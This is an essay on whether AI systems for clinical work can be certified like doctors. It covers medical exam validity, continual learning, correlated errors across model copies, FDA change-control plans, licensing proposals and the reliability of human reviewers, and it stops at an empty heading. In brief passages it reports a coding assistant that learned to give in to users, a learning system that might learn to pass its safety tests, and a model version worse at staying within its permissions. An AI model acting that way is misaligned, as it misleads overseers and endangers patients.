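Some of the best evidence that medical exams measure something useful comes from a 2014 study of hospital deaths. Norcini and colleagues linked scores on part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all graduated from medical schools abroad. Patients of the higher-scoring doctors were less likely to die in hospital, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* describes this as the only study until then to relate exam results to patient outcomes, and adds that Norcini and colleagues imply that the link is causal without directly discussing whether it is.

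Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed newer data on 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and five conditions, including pneumonia and stroke, in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*. Patients' odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) when their doctor's score was one standard deviation higher. That is roughly the gap between an average candidate and one who outscores five in six. About 27 in every 1,000 patients died. At that rate, about 28 in 1,000 patients would die under doctors who scored one standard deviation below average, compared with about 25 under doctors who scored one standard deviation above.

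The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the exam data and has an interest in a favourable result. The effect is also small, and differences between hospitals accounted for more of the variation in deaths (12%) than differences between doctors (5%). Chan and colleagues complain that the Canadian knowledge exam does not track performance in residency, which suggests that the link depends on the exam and the outcome. Still, three deaths in 1,000 are worth preventing, and an exam is a cheap way to screen a whole profession.

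Hardly anyone would conclude from this result that a language model scoring three standard deviations above the average doctor would give its patients 17% lower odds of dying (6% per standard deviation, compounded). Every doctor in the data had passed the exam, trained for years under supervision and treated patients in person. Among such doctors, a high score probably goes along with diligence and a habit of checking, which may be what keeps patients alive, but a model can get a high score without either.

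Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express the problem formally. Designers of psychological and educational tests often model a person's answer to a question as:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly that ability affects the answer, α is a baseline that doesn't depend on ability, and ε is chance. Designers estimate α and λ from the answers of the people the test is for. They can use the test on a new group only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that candidates with the same ability are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. If a model has memorised the answer to a question about drug interactions, α is high for that question and λ is close to zero, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of ability.

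Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests designed for it. Their argument is most convincing for their main example, a personality questionnaire, because nobody knows what extraversion would be in a model. But a clinic only needs to know whether a high score predicts safe renewals, not whether the model has clinical ability in the human sense.

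In principle, researchers could answer that question as Norcini and colleagues did, by comparing models' scores with what happens to patients. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, gives full marks on one criterion only if designers supply at least preliminary evidence that scores correlate with performance in clinical use. Getting that evidence by comparing death rates would be very slow. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28 and 25 deaths per 1,000, and the developers might well have replaced both models before it ended.

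### What exams leave out

Exam designers choose questions that distinguish between candidates, so they leave out what nearly everyone can do. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that an AI system may lack exactly those abilities. His example is a program that can explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a New York school exam, but can't say whether a watermelon can be folded. Exams also rarely reward candidates for admitting ignorance, though a doctor who never admitted it would be dangerous.

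Davis was writing about the generation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which failed one question because of a stray space at the end of a line. Today's models are far better, but recent medical tests still find gaps that would be surprising in a doctor. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material. They scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised cases, and 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases. In the laboratory cases, the models were fairly good at identifying the relevant facts about the patient (0.770 on average) but very poor at matching them to evidence (0.165) and making recommendations (0.160).

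These figures don't prove that the models were worse than doctors, because strict grading can lower anyone's score. But the models' ranking also changed from level to level, so a hospital couldn't rely on the guideline scores even to choose between models.

In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a model must interview a simulated patient, request examinations and record a diagnosis within a fixed number of turns. The 31 models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The best model succeeded on fewer than 30% of the 333 tasks, although diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%. A correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a model asked sensible questions before making it. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) notes that written exams leave out much of the job, including taking a history and deciding with incomplete information.

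A model may answer correctly for the wrong reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) gave Spain's exam for entry to specialist training to open models small enough to run on one workstation. In 13% to 38% of their correct answers, the models rejected at least one wrong option for a medically unsound reason. Their accuracy didn't change when the researchers removed or swapped the clinical images, so they were apparently answering from the text alone. An examiner would be unlikely to check whether a human candidate had looked at the images. Stronger models may do better than the ones tested.

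Pass marks also transfer badly to AI models, because examiners set them according to how hard people find the questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question national exam in Brazil. Models partly reproduce the human ranking of questions from easy to hard, but how closely they match it varies widely between subjects and tests. A pass mark that separates safe doctors from unsafe ones may therefore not do the same for models.

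All this makes an AI system harder to certify than a person, because testers have to check abilities that medical exams take for granted in doctors. Davis recommends including problems that seem easy, flawed input, and tasks that combine two abilities. For a program that handles prescriptions, testers could invent a patient who asks to renew a drug, misspells its name, and mentions in passing that she stopped taking it last year.

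### Practice does not teach a frozen model

Suppose a new doctor renews a prescription without noticing that the drug interacts badly with another the patient takes, and a pharmacist phones to tell her. She will probably watch for that interaction for the rest of her career. If a prescription program that doesn't learn from use makes the same mistake, it may repeat it for the next 40 patients who take both drugs, unless the developer changes the program.

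The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, considers language models' failure to improve on the job the main reason companies struggle to use them as employees. He had spent perhaps more than 100 hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his show. He rated the models' work at five out of ten, which he found impressive, but it never got better. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

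Models do adapt within a session. Patel found that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Saving a summary helps only partly. He had seen a coding tool undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work.

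Better training and better harnesses have made models much more useful since June 2025, even though models don't learn on the job. But this progress between versions doesn't answer Patel's point about an employee who has worked with the same people for six months. Much of a family doctor's value similarly comes from knowing individual patients, including which ones never mention pain.

In a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected developers to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also argued, in a passage reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), that training models on particular software, such as Excel, will be pointless if models soon learn on the job. That seems too strong, since a developer can teach a skill once and give it to every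 copy of the model. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

### The case for learning from experience

Other researchers see learning during use as the way to build much better systems. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human-written data is running out as a source of improvement, and that a system that only imitates people is unlikely to become much more capable than they are. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more using proof-checking software. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

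Silver and Sutton object to training AI systems on experts' opinions of the systems' actions. An expert usually judges an action before seeing its consequences, so the system can't discover a good strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer rewards based on what happens afterwards, such as changes in a patient's resting heart rate. A user could choose which outcomes matter and correct the choice over time.

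Their objection applies to tests as well as training. Utah counts how often doctors agree with Doctronic's program, so the program would score lower for being right where the doctors were wrong. Measuring patient outcomes avoids this problem but takes longer than having software check a proof, since a bad prescription renewal may take months to put someone in hospital. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world experience takes time, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

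Both men have since joined companies that pursue the idea. Richard Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, without the usual initial training on human data, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which is investing in the company, so their account is evidence of the company's ambition and funding but doesn't show that it has a working system.

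A frozen model is easier to certify than one that keeps learning, because it doesn't develop new faults. But it also keeps the faults it has, and Silver and Sutton warn that it can become badly suited to new conditions. A model frozen in January will have no information about a drug interaction that researchers discover in June unless somebody supplies it.

A developer can give a model information from past work through a memory, a store of notes that the model reads while it works. An engineer can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably from a model's parameters, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. A memory can still change how a program behaves, even when its parameters are fixed. If a note says that a patient's kidney tests are always normal, the program may stop asking about them. Testers should therefore treat the memory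 as part of the system and test the program with a year's worth of notes as well as with none.

### One test covers every copy, and so does one flaw

Licensing boards have to examine doctors individually, because one doctor's good result is little evidence of another's competence. Copies of a frozen model are identical, so a single set of tests covers all of them. Certification therefore takes much less work, but any flaw the tests miss is present in every copy.

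If 1,000 doctors each handle 1,000 prescription renewals a year, and a dangerous pair of drugs turns up once in every 1,000 renewals, the doctors will see the pair about 1,000 times a year. If each doctor has a 10% chance of missing it each time, and their errors are independent, they will miss about 100 cases, and almost always between 70 and 130.

Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one program replace the doctors. The assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the program has a blind spot for this pair of drugs. If it does, every copy will miss every case; otherwise none will miss any. The expected number of misses is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

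Real errors usually fall between these extremes. Doctors who learned from the same textbook share some mistakes, and copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question. Statisticians describe how far errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for a completely shared blind spot. With n cases and a chance p of missing each, the standard deviation of the number of misses is:

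√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation between errors | Expected misses in 1,000 cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent doctors) | 100 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 (shared blind spot) | 100 | 300 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread. An official who looks only at the average error rate would judge all four situations equally safe.

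Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two doctors each independently miss 10% of dangerous cases, both will miss only 1% of them. A second copy of a program with the blind spot will miss the same cases as the first, so it adds no protection against them.

However, a shared flaw is easier to find if somebody thinks to look for it. A single test case with the two drugs would expose it in every copy, whereas a board would have to test all 1,000 doctors to learn which of them had it. It is also easier to repair, because the developer can correct every copy with one update, while retraining 1,000 doctors might take years.

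Finding the flaw after release depends on who collects the reports. In this example, each clinic would see the dangerous pair about once a year and might attribute a bad result to chance. Because all the clinics together would see it nearly three times a day, a central register could reveal the pattern within weeks, even if no single clinic ever noticed it.

Patel expects copies that learn on the job to pool their lessons, so that a discovery at one clinic would reach all the others. Pooling would remove much of the disadvantage of a frozen model, but it would spread mistaken lessons just as easily.

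### The same patient, a thousand times

A tester can give a model the same case 1,000 times and start each run afresh, whereas a doctor would remember the patient by the second attempt. If the model mishandles an invented patient in 30 of 1,000 runs, its error rate for that patient is probably between 2% and 4%. An examiner who watches a doctor get a case right once can't tell whether she would do so every time.

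Repetition makes AI easier to certify, but repeating the same cases can't replace testing varied ones. Suppose a program always mishandles 2% of patients and always handles the rest correctly. If testers ran it 1,000 times on each of ten invented patients, there is an 82% chance that all ten would be patients it handles correctly. The testers would then see 10,000 perfect results. If they instead ran it once on each of 10,000 different patients, they would see about 200 failures.

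It is often better to do both, for instance by running the program 20 times on each of 500 patients. In this example, the program would fail every time on about ten of the patients, and the repeats would distinguish them from patients on whom it fails only occasionally. Developers can then look for what the ten have in common.

Testers can also change one irrelevant detail between runs, such as the patient's spelling or the order in which she lists her medicines. Davis warns that AI systems can be sensitive to changes a person would hardly notice, and this is an easy way to check for that.

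### When an update undoes the test

An update can change an AI system overnight, while a doctor's skills normally change over years. A doctor who qualifies at 30 may still be licensed at 60, using methods that did not exist when she took her exams. Regulators accept this because people usually keep their old skills as they acquire new ones, although that assumption isn't entirely safe. FAIMER (2010), a foundation that studies medical education, reports that patients' death rates in hospital rise with the number of years since their doctor graduated, and are lower when the doctor has specialty certification.

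An update can make a program worse at things it used to do well, even if it is better on average. Suppose the old version of a sepsis model catches 400 of 500 test patients who had sepsis, and the new version catches 405. The new version may have caught 35 patients the old one missed, but missed 30 the old one caught. Nurses who have learned where the old version was weak won't know about those 30 new misses.

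For example, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within its permissions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned updates to medical AI in advance, through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the expected changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

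A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on data from additional hospitals. It could require a test on 5,000 patients whose records are never used in training, a minimum detection rate for each age group, and a way to restore the old version. It could also limit the number of patients the old version caught but the new one misses. Counting them would reveal the 30 new misses that don't show up in the average. Extending the model from adults to newborns would normally need a fresh review, because it would change what the device is for.

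These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. A developer who replaces the language model in a prescription program with a new generation can't list everything that will change. The plan could still specify the tests, but its value would depend on how good those tests are.

The UN bans driving systems that modify themselves in service. A manufacturer can still retrain the system on data from its cars and release an update, but it can't let each car learn on its own. If cars could do that, one that had spent a winter in Oslo would soon differ from one that had spent it in Madrid, and a test of either would be weak evidence about the other. The ban preserves the advantage of identical copies but makes adaptation slower.

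Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. A model that kept learning during use could change after it was evaluated. The coding assistant in the Oxford essay, for instance, gradually learned to give in to users. If it talked to many security researchers, it could also learn more about breaking into systems than it knew when it passed its tests. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge with new, and a model's safety training is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, so new learning could overwrite that training too.

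Repeating the tests continuously is an obvious remedy, but according to the essay, a learning system may then learn to pass them. Testers could reduce this risk by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards, so that the version in use never learns from the test. Another proposal in the essay is to limit how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested. A clinic could run the same 500 invented renewals every night and stop the program if more than five decisions differed from the approved version's. This check would miss any drift that affected only other cases.

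For that reason, the essay expresses the hope that researchers will learn to monitor the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour, as a mechanic checks that the brakes are still connected. Current methods for studying those mechanisms assume a model that doesn't change, so this is still a research goal, and regulators couldn't require it yet.

Silver and Sutton think that learning could also make systems safer. A learning system could notice when its behaviour upsets people and change it, and its developers could correct a badly chosen goal step by step. They also concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods. Their proposal would require regulators to trust the way a system learns, as licensing boards already do with doctors. But the boards have generations of experience with how doctors change after they qualify, and nobody has comparable experience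 with AI systems that learn in use.

### How much of its record can a new version keep?

Resetting the count of clean cases to zero after every update would be a harsh rule for a program updated monthly. But if a new version kept the whole record, a developer could build a good record with one version and then replace that version with a quite different one. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for driverless cars falls between these two rules.

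A simpler approach is to give old cases less weight. Suppose a prescription program has handled 30,000 renewals without a dangerous error, and the assessor counts each old case as a tenth of a new one. The new version would then start with the equivalent of 3,000 clean cases, and by the rule of three the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 clean cases of its own, the bound would be about 1 in 1,700. The weakness of this method is that the arithmetic provides no way to choose the weight.

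Developers can get better evidence by running the old cases through the new version. If it made the same decision in 29,700 of the 30,000, doctors would need to review only the 300 that changed. At five minutes each, that would take 25 hours instead of 2,500 for the full set. If the doctors found no dangerous errors among the 300, developers could reasonably apply most of the old record to the new version. If nobody reviewed them, all 300 might be dangerous errors, and the error rate could be as high as 1%.

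This works best for systems that read a fixed record, such as a sepsis model. A prescription program asks questions, and a new version may ask one that the recorded patient was never asked. A simulated patient could answer it, but the answer would be invented. The new version would also inherit any unnoticed errors in the old one.

How much of a program's record carries over should therefore depend on the size of the change. If an engineer removes flecainide from the list of permitted drugs and changes nothing else, nearly all of the evidence about the other drugs still applies. But after the developer moves the program to a new language model, the old record is mostly evidence of how careful the developer is and how difficult the work is.

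### What the comparison gets right

Limited scope is at least as useful for machines as for people. Davis thinks a system prone to bizarre errors can still do useful work if it stays within its speciality, receives only inputs it can handle, and works where someone can prevent or catch its errors. A good doctor often recognises when a case is beyond her and calls a specialist. Because a program may fail to do this, its limits need to be enforced in ordinary code wherever possible, so that they hold even if the language model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

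Giving more independence in stages also works for AI, though its purpose is to gather evidence about the system rather than to teach it. Some people would make this a formal residency for AI. The stages can differ by task. A program could renew vitamin prescriptions on its own while doctors still approved every blood thinner, just as a hospital may let a junior doctor stitch wounds long before she operates. The main difference is that a program may have to repeat a stage after a major update, which a doctor rarely has to do.

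Withdrawing permission is in some ways simpler for a machine than for a doctor. A medical board may spend months investigating one doctor, but a developer can switch off every copy of a program in an afternoon. Suspending a single copy would make little sense if the others had the same fault. But 1,000 clinics would then lose the program on the same day, and some may no longer have the staff to renew prescriptions without it. A state that wants to be able to withdraw permission therefore has to make sure that clinics keep another way to renew prescriptions and have tried it recently.

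## Must a capable system first work under supervision?

A new doctor's residency does three things. It teaches her, because senior doctors correct her mistakes and she remembers the corrections. It produces evidence, because those doctors see how she works and can judge whether she is ready to work alone. It also limits harm, because they can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient takes it. A hospital has little reason to separate these functions, since residency provides all three, but a regulator deciding whether an AI system needs a similar period must consider each one separately, because the system may need only some of them.

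Teaching is the easiest reason for supervision to dismiss, because a frozen model doesn't learn from its reviewed cases. Evidence from real patients is still needed. Whether supervision limits harm depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who catches most of the system's mistakes protects patients, one who approves everything only adds delay, and one who often overrules correct decisions makes care worse. Regulators can also limit harm, for example by admitting few patients at first or allowing only low-risk drugs.

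### Two proposals for licensing AI

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a person's approval. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) says that independent practice "may still be a stretch" and proposes licensing AI much as states license clinicians. The FDA currently treats medical AI as a device and has cleared more than 1,000 tools, mostly for narrow tasks. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises why device regulation suits language models badly: developers update them often, they have too many uses to list on a label, and several companies may have built parts of one product, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for it.

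In April 2026 JAMA published a second proposal, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. It concerns AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | National "board examinations" for AI, covering a predefined list of competencies | A score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE, plus any relevant specialty exams |
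| Supervised period | A "residency" in nationally accredited centres | A set number of patients in the clinic, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
| Licence | Lists the functions, the patients and the degree of independence | Covers defined tasks in one setting |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus reports of clinical performance | Every one or two years, with continuous monitoring |
| Regulator | Ideally a federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department |

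Under the Bressman plan, each hospital would also decide which licensed functions to allow, as it does with surgeons, and could withdraw one if results fell below a threshold. According to a summary from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a disciplinary board could put a system on probation, demand a repair or revoke its licence, and would list disciplined models in a public database. Liability would depend on how independently the system works. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions, and the developer would become liable for lower-risk ones as the system gained independence in them.

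To explain his plan, Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. There, an AI system that had passed its exams and supervised period might take histories and recommend next steps, but it would not prescribe without a clinician and would hand serious or unfamiliar cases to a person. Bergman argues that AI that only helps doctors work faster can't close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients they can treat. Only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add capacity, so the supervised period must eventually end for the plan to work.

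In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the Bressman article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the idea a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. But they expect that a central regulator would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone used it on patients. They also consider liability unresolved, and doubt that a body like a medical board could acquire the expertise to judge AI. Bressman and colleagues do offer a rule for liability, but people would dispute it in the cases that matter, such as whether a doctor was supervising if she glanced at a renewal for four seconds before the program issued it.

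The examinations look like the weakest part of both plans, because a high score predicts much less about a model than about a doctor. Most of the evidence must therefore come from the reviewed cases, but Bergman did not say how many there should be. Reviewing 300 cases without finding a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Annual retesting is also a poor fit for models that developers may replace several times a year, a problem the Bressman group itself raised about device regulation.

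Some states may act before Congress does. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, would license autonomous clinical AI according to its role and the risk of the condition. It would forbid regulations that protect the incomes of human practitioners. Bergman would rather have the federal government certify competence and the states regulate scope, supervision and enforcement. Otherwise, a developer could apply in the state with the easiest test. The FDA has published a discussion paper that considers assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

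### The case for letting a capable system work alone

In August 2026, four months after the licensing proposal, Emanuel published a very different-sounding paper in JAMA with Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at Penn. Its title asks whether autonomous AI will exceed AI-aided physicians as the best medical care, and the authors conclude that it probably will. They expect superior AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. They name five kinds of work: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease.

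The Khoslas stand to gain if regulators agree. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and that his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* notes that Curai still uses a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. In response to complaints about these interests, the oncologist Vinay Prasad says that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. His reply criticises JAMA more than it defends the paper, and the evidence has to be judged on its merits either way.

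The general argument against a supervised period has four premises, and the August paper bears mainly on the last.

Training can give a model more cases than any doctor sees in a career. A doctor who treats 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, for 35 years handles 154,000 visits, and a developer can train a model on many times that number of records. The model therefore doesn't need a period of supervised work in order to learn. Training on records does much less to replace supervision as a source of evidence that the model is competent, because a record contains only what somebody wrote down, which may be wrong. A reader commenting on Prasad's essay claims to have seen a live record in which one patient was both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. Records also don't show what would have happened if the doctor had chosen another treatment.

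Developers can also run tests at a scale that no residency could match, and the August paper cites several in which AI did far better than doctors. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, against 37% for primary care doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and would probably score higher, but a lead over doctors who could not look anything up would still be a poor guide to performance in a clinic.

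Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the paper's thesis "unproven" for that reason. Emanuel told Southwick that AI does need testing in real clinics, and that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment prevents it.

The third premise is that delay leads to deaths. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in a reply published on their critic's site (Wachter, 2026, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*), point to about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and to studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living at home had prescriptions for drugs considered inappropriate for them. If an AI system would make fewer such mistakes, every month of waiting harms somebody.

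The argument is sound if the system really is better, so its strength depends on how sure anyone can be of that. Suppose doctors make a harmful error in 10 of every 1,000 visits, and a developer believes that its system would make 8. Over a million visits, waiting for a trial to finish would then lead to 2,000 more harmful errors. But if the system would make 14, waiting would prevent 4,000. In this example, waiting does less harm on average if the chance that the system would make 14 is more than one in three. Patients in a supervised trial also get whatever benefit the system has while others wait. Bergman's rural patients may wait weeks or drive for hours to see anyone, so for them the system should be compared with late care or none, which makes delay more harmful.

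### When review does more harm than good

The fourth premise is the disputed one. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. Whether that is true depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of decisions the system gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The share of correct decisions after review is:

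a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × f. The table shows how strict this condition becomes for a reviewer who catches half of all errors.

| System's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 0.5% |
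| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 0.05% |

Emanuel is therefore right about the arithmetic. A doctor reviewing a system that is right 99.9% of the time would have to leave alone more than 1,999 of every 2,000 correct decisions.

But the calculation weights all errors equally, even though a needless blood test only delays a renewal while a missed danger can kill. If one missed danger does as much harm as 100 needless delays, the last figure in the table rises from 0.05% to 5%. In Utah, doctors delayed about 6% of the recommended renewals even though a second doctor thought them appropriate, so with those numbers review would prevent about as much harm as it caused. Review is much harder to justify when the reviewer replaces the system's decision with her own, because a wrong replacement can be as dangerous as a wrong original.

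### How reliable are human reviewers?

Two human tendencies make review less effective. Automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, leads reviewers to miss errors. Algorithm aversion, the habit of distrusting a program even when it is known to be more accurate, leads them to overrule good decisions. The August paper cites a finding that algorithm aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The two habits don't cancel out, because automation bias lowers c while algorithm aversion raises f.

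The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination improved results when people alone did better than AI alone, but when AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. The systems in those experiments are outdated, but the finding may still hold for newer ones because it depends on how people treat advice.

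The most quoted example in medicine comes from a randomised trial the same year. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians had access to a language model, and the other half had only their usual resources. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The physicians could use the model as they liked while solving the cases themselves, but nobody asked them to review its answers. The trial therefore shows that access to GPT-4 helped them little, but not that they would have made its finished answers worse.

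Researchers have to plant errors to find out how reviewers treat them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

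The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results. The last two are calculated from them, and the final column assumes that radiologists would treat better advice the same way.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Overall, if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 74% |
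| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 79% |
| The suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% | 90% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the planted errors. They would be barely more accurate than advice that was right 70% of the time, and no group would come close to matching advice that was right 90% of the time. This supports the August paper. However, the radiologists rated every mammogram themselves, on a scale where neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. A reviewer whose only task was to object to clear mistakes would probably leave more of the correct suggestions alone. The tool was also simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not the quality of a real product.

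Other studies found the same weakness. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic exercise in which 223 health professionals were far more likely to decide correctly when the AI's advice was correct, but were less accurate with wrong advice than with none. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations from the system don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The problem predates language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which faulty alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

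Reviewers may perform worse in real working conditions than in experiments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports law professor Nicholson Price's argument that rushed clinics leave little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short. Reviewers also come to trust a system that is usually right. In an interview published by Health Populi, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter repeats the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello's question of whether it is fair for the doctor to be sued when an AI that was right the last 20 times goes wrong. The better the system, the longer the run of correct answers before each error, so reviewers are likely to be least alert when an error comes.

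Newer work is closer to practice but doesn't settle the question. In a study of 461 real patient visits, an AI system at Cedars-Sinai interviewed patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians could see its recommendations before making their own. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that 77.1% of the AI's recommendations were optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'. Because the patients were real and described their own symptoms, the study is some of the best evidence for that article's claim. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, discussing what is evidently the same study, notes that it covered only the simplest complaints in virtual urgent care. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases, which someone else had to handle.

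In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. These results support supervised use in a hospital whose alternative is doctors without AI, but a hospital that could safely let the AI work alone might lose accuracy by adding a doctor.

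Designing the work around reviewers' weaknesses may also improve their performance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a newer randomised simulation in which an AI made suggestions during the conversation with the patient. The paper found signs of overreliance too, and it cites other studies suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they have been trained to use it.

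### The replies to the August paper

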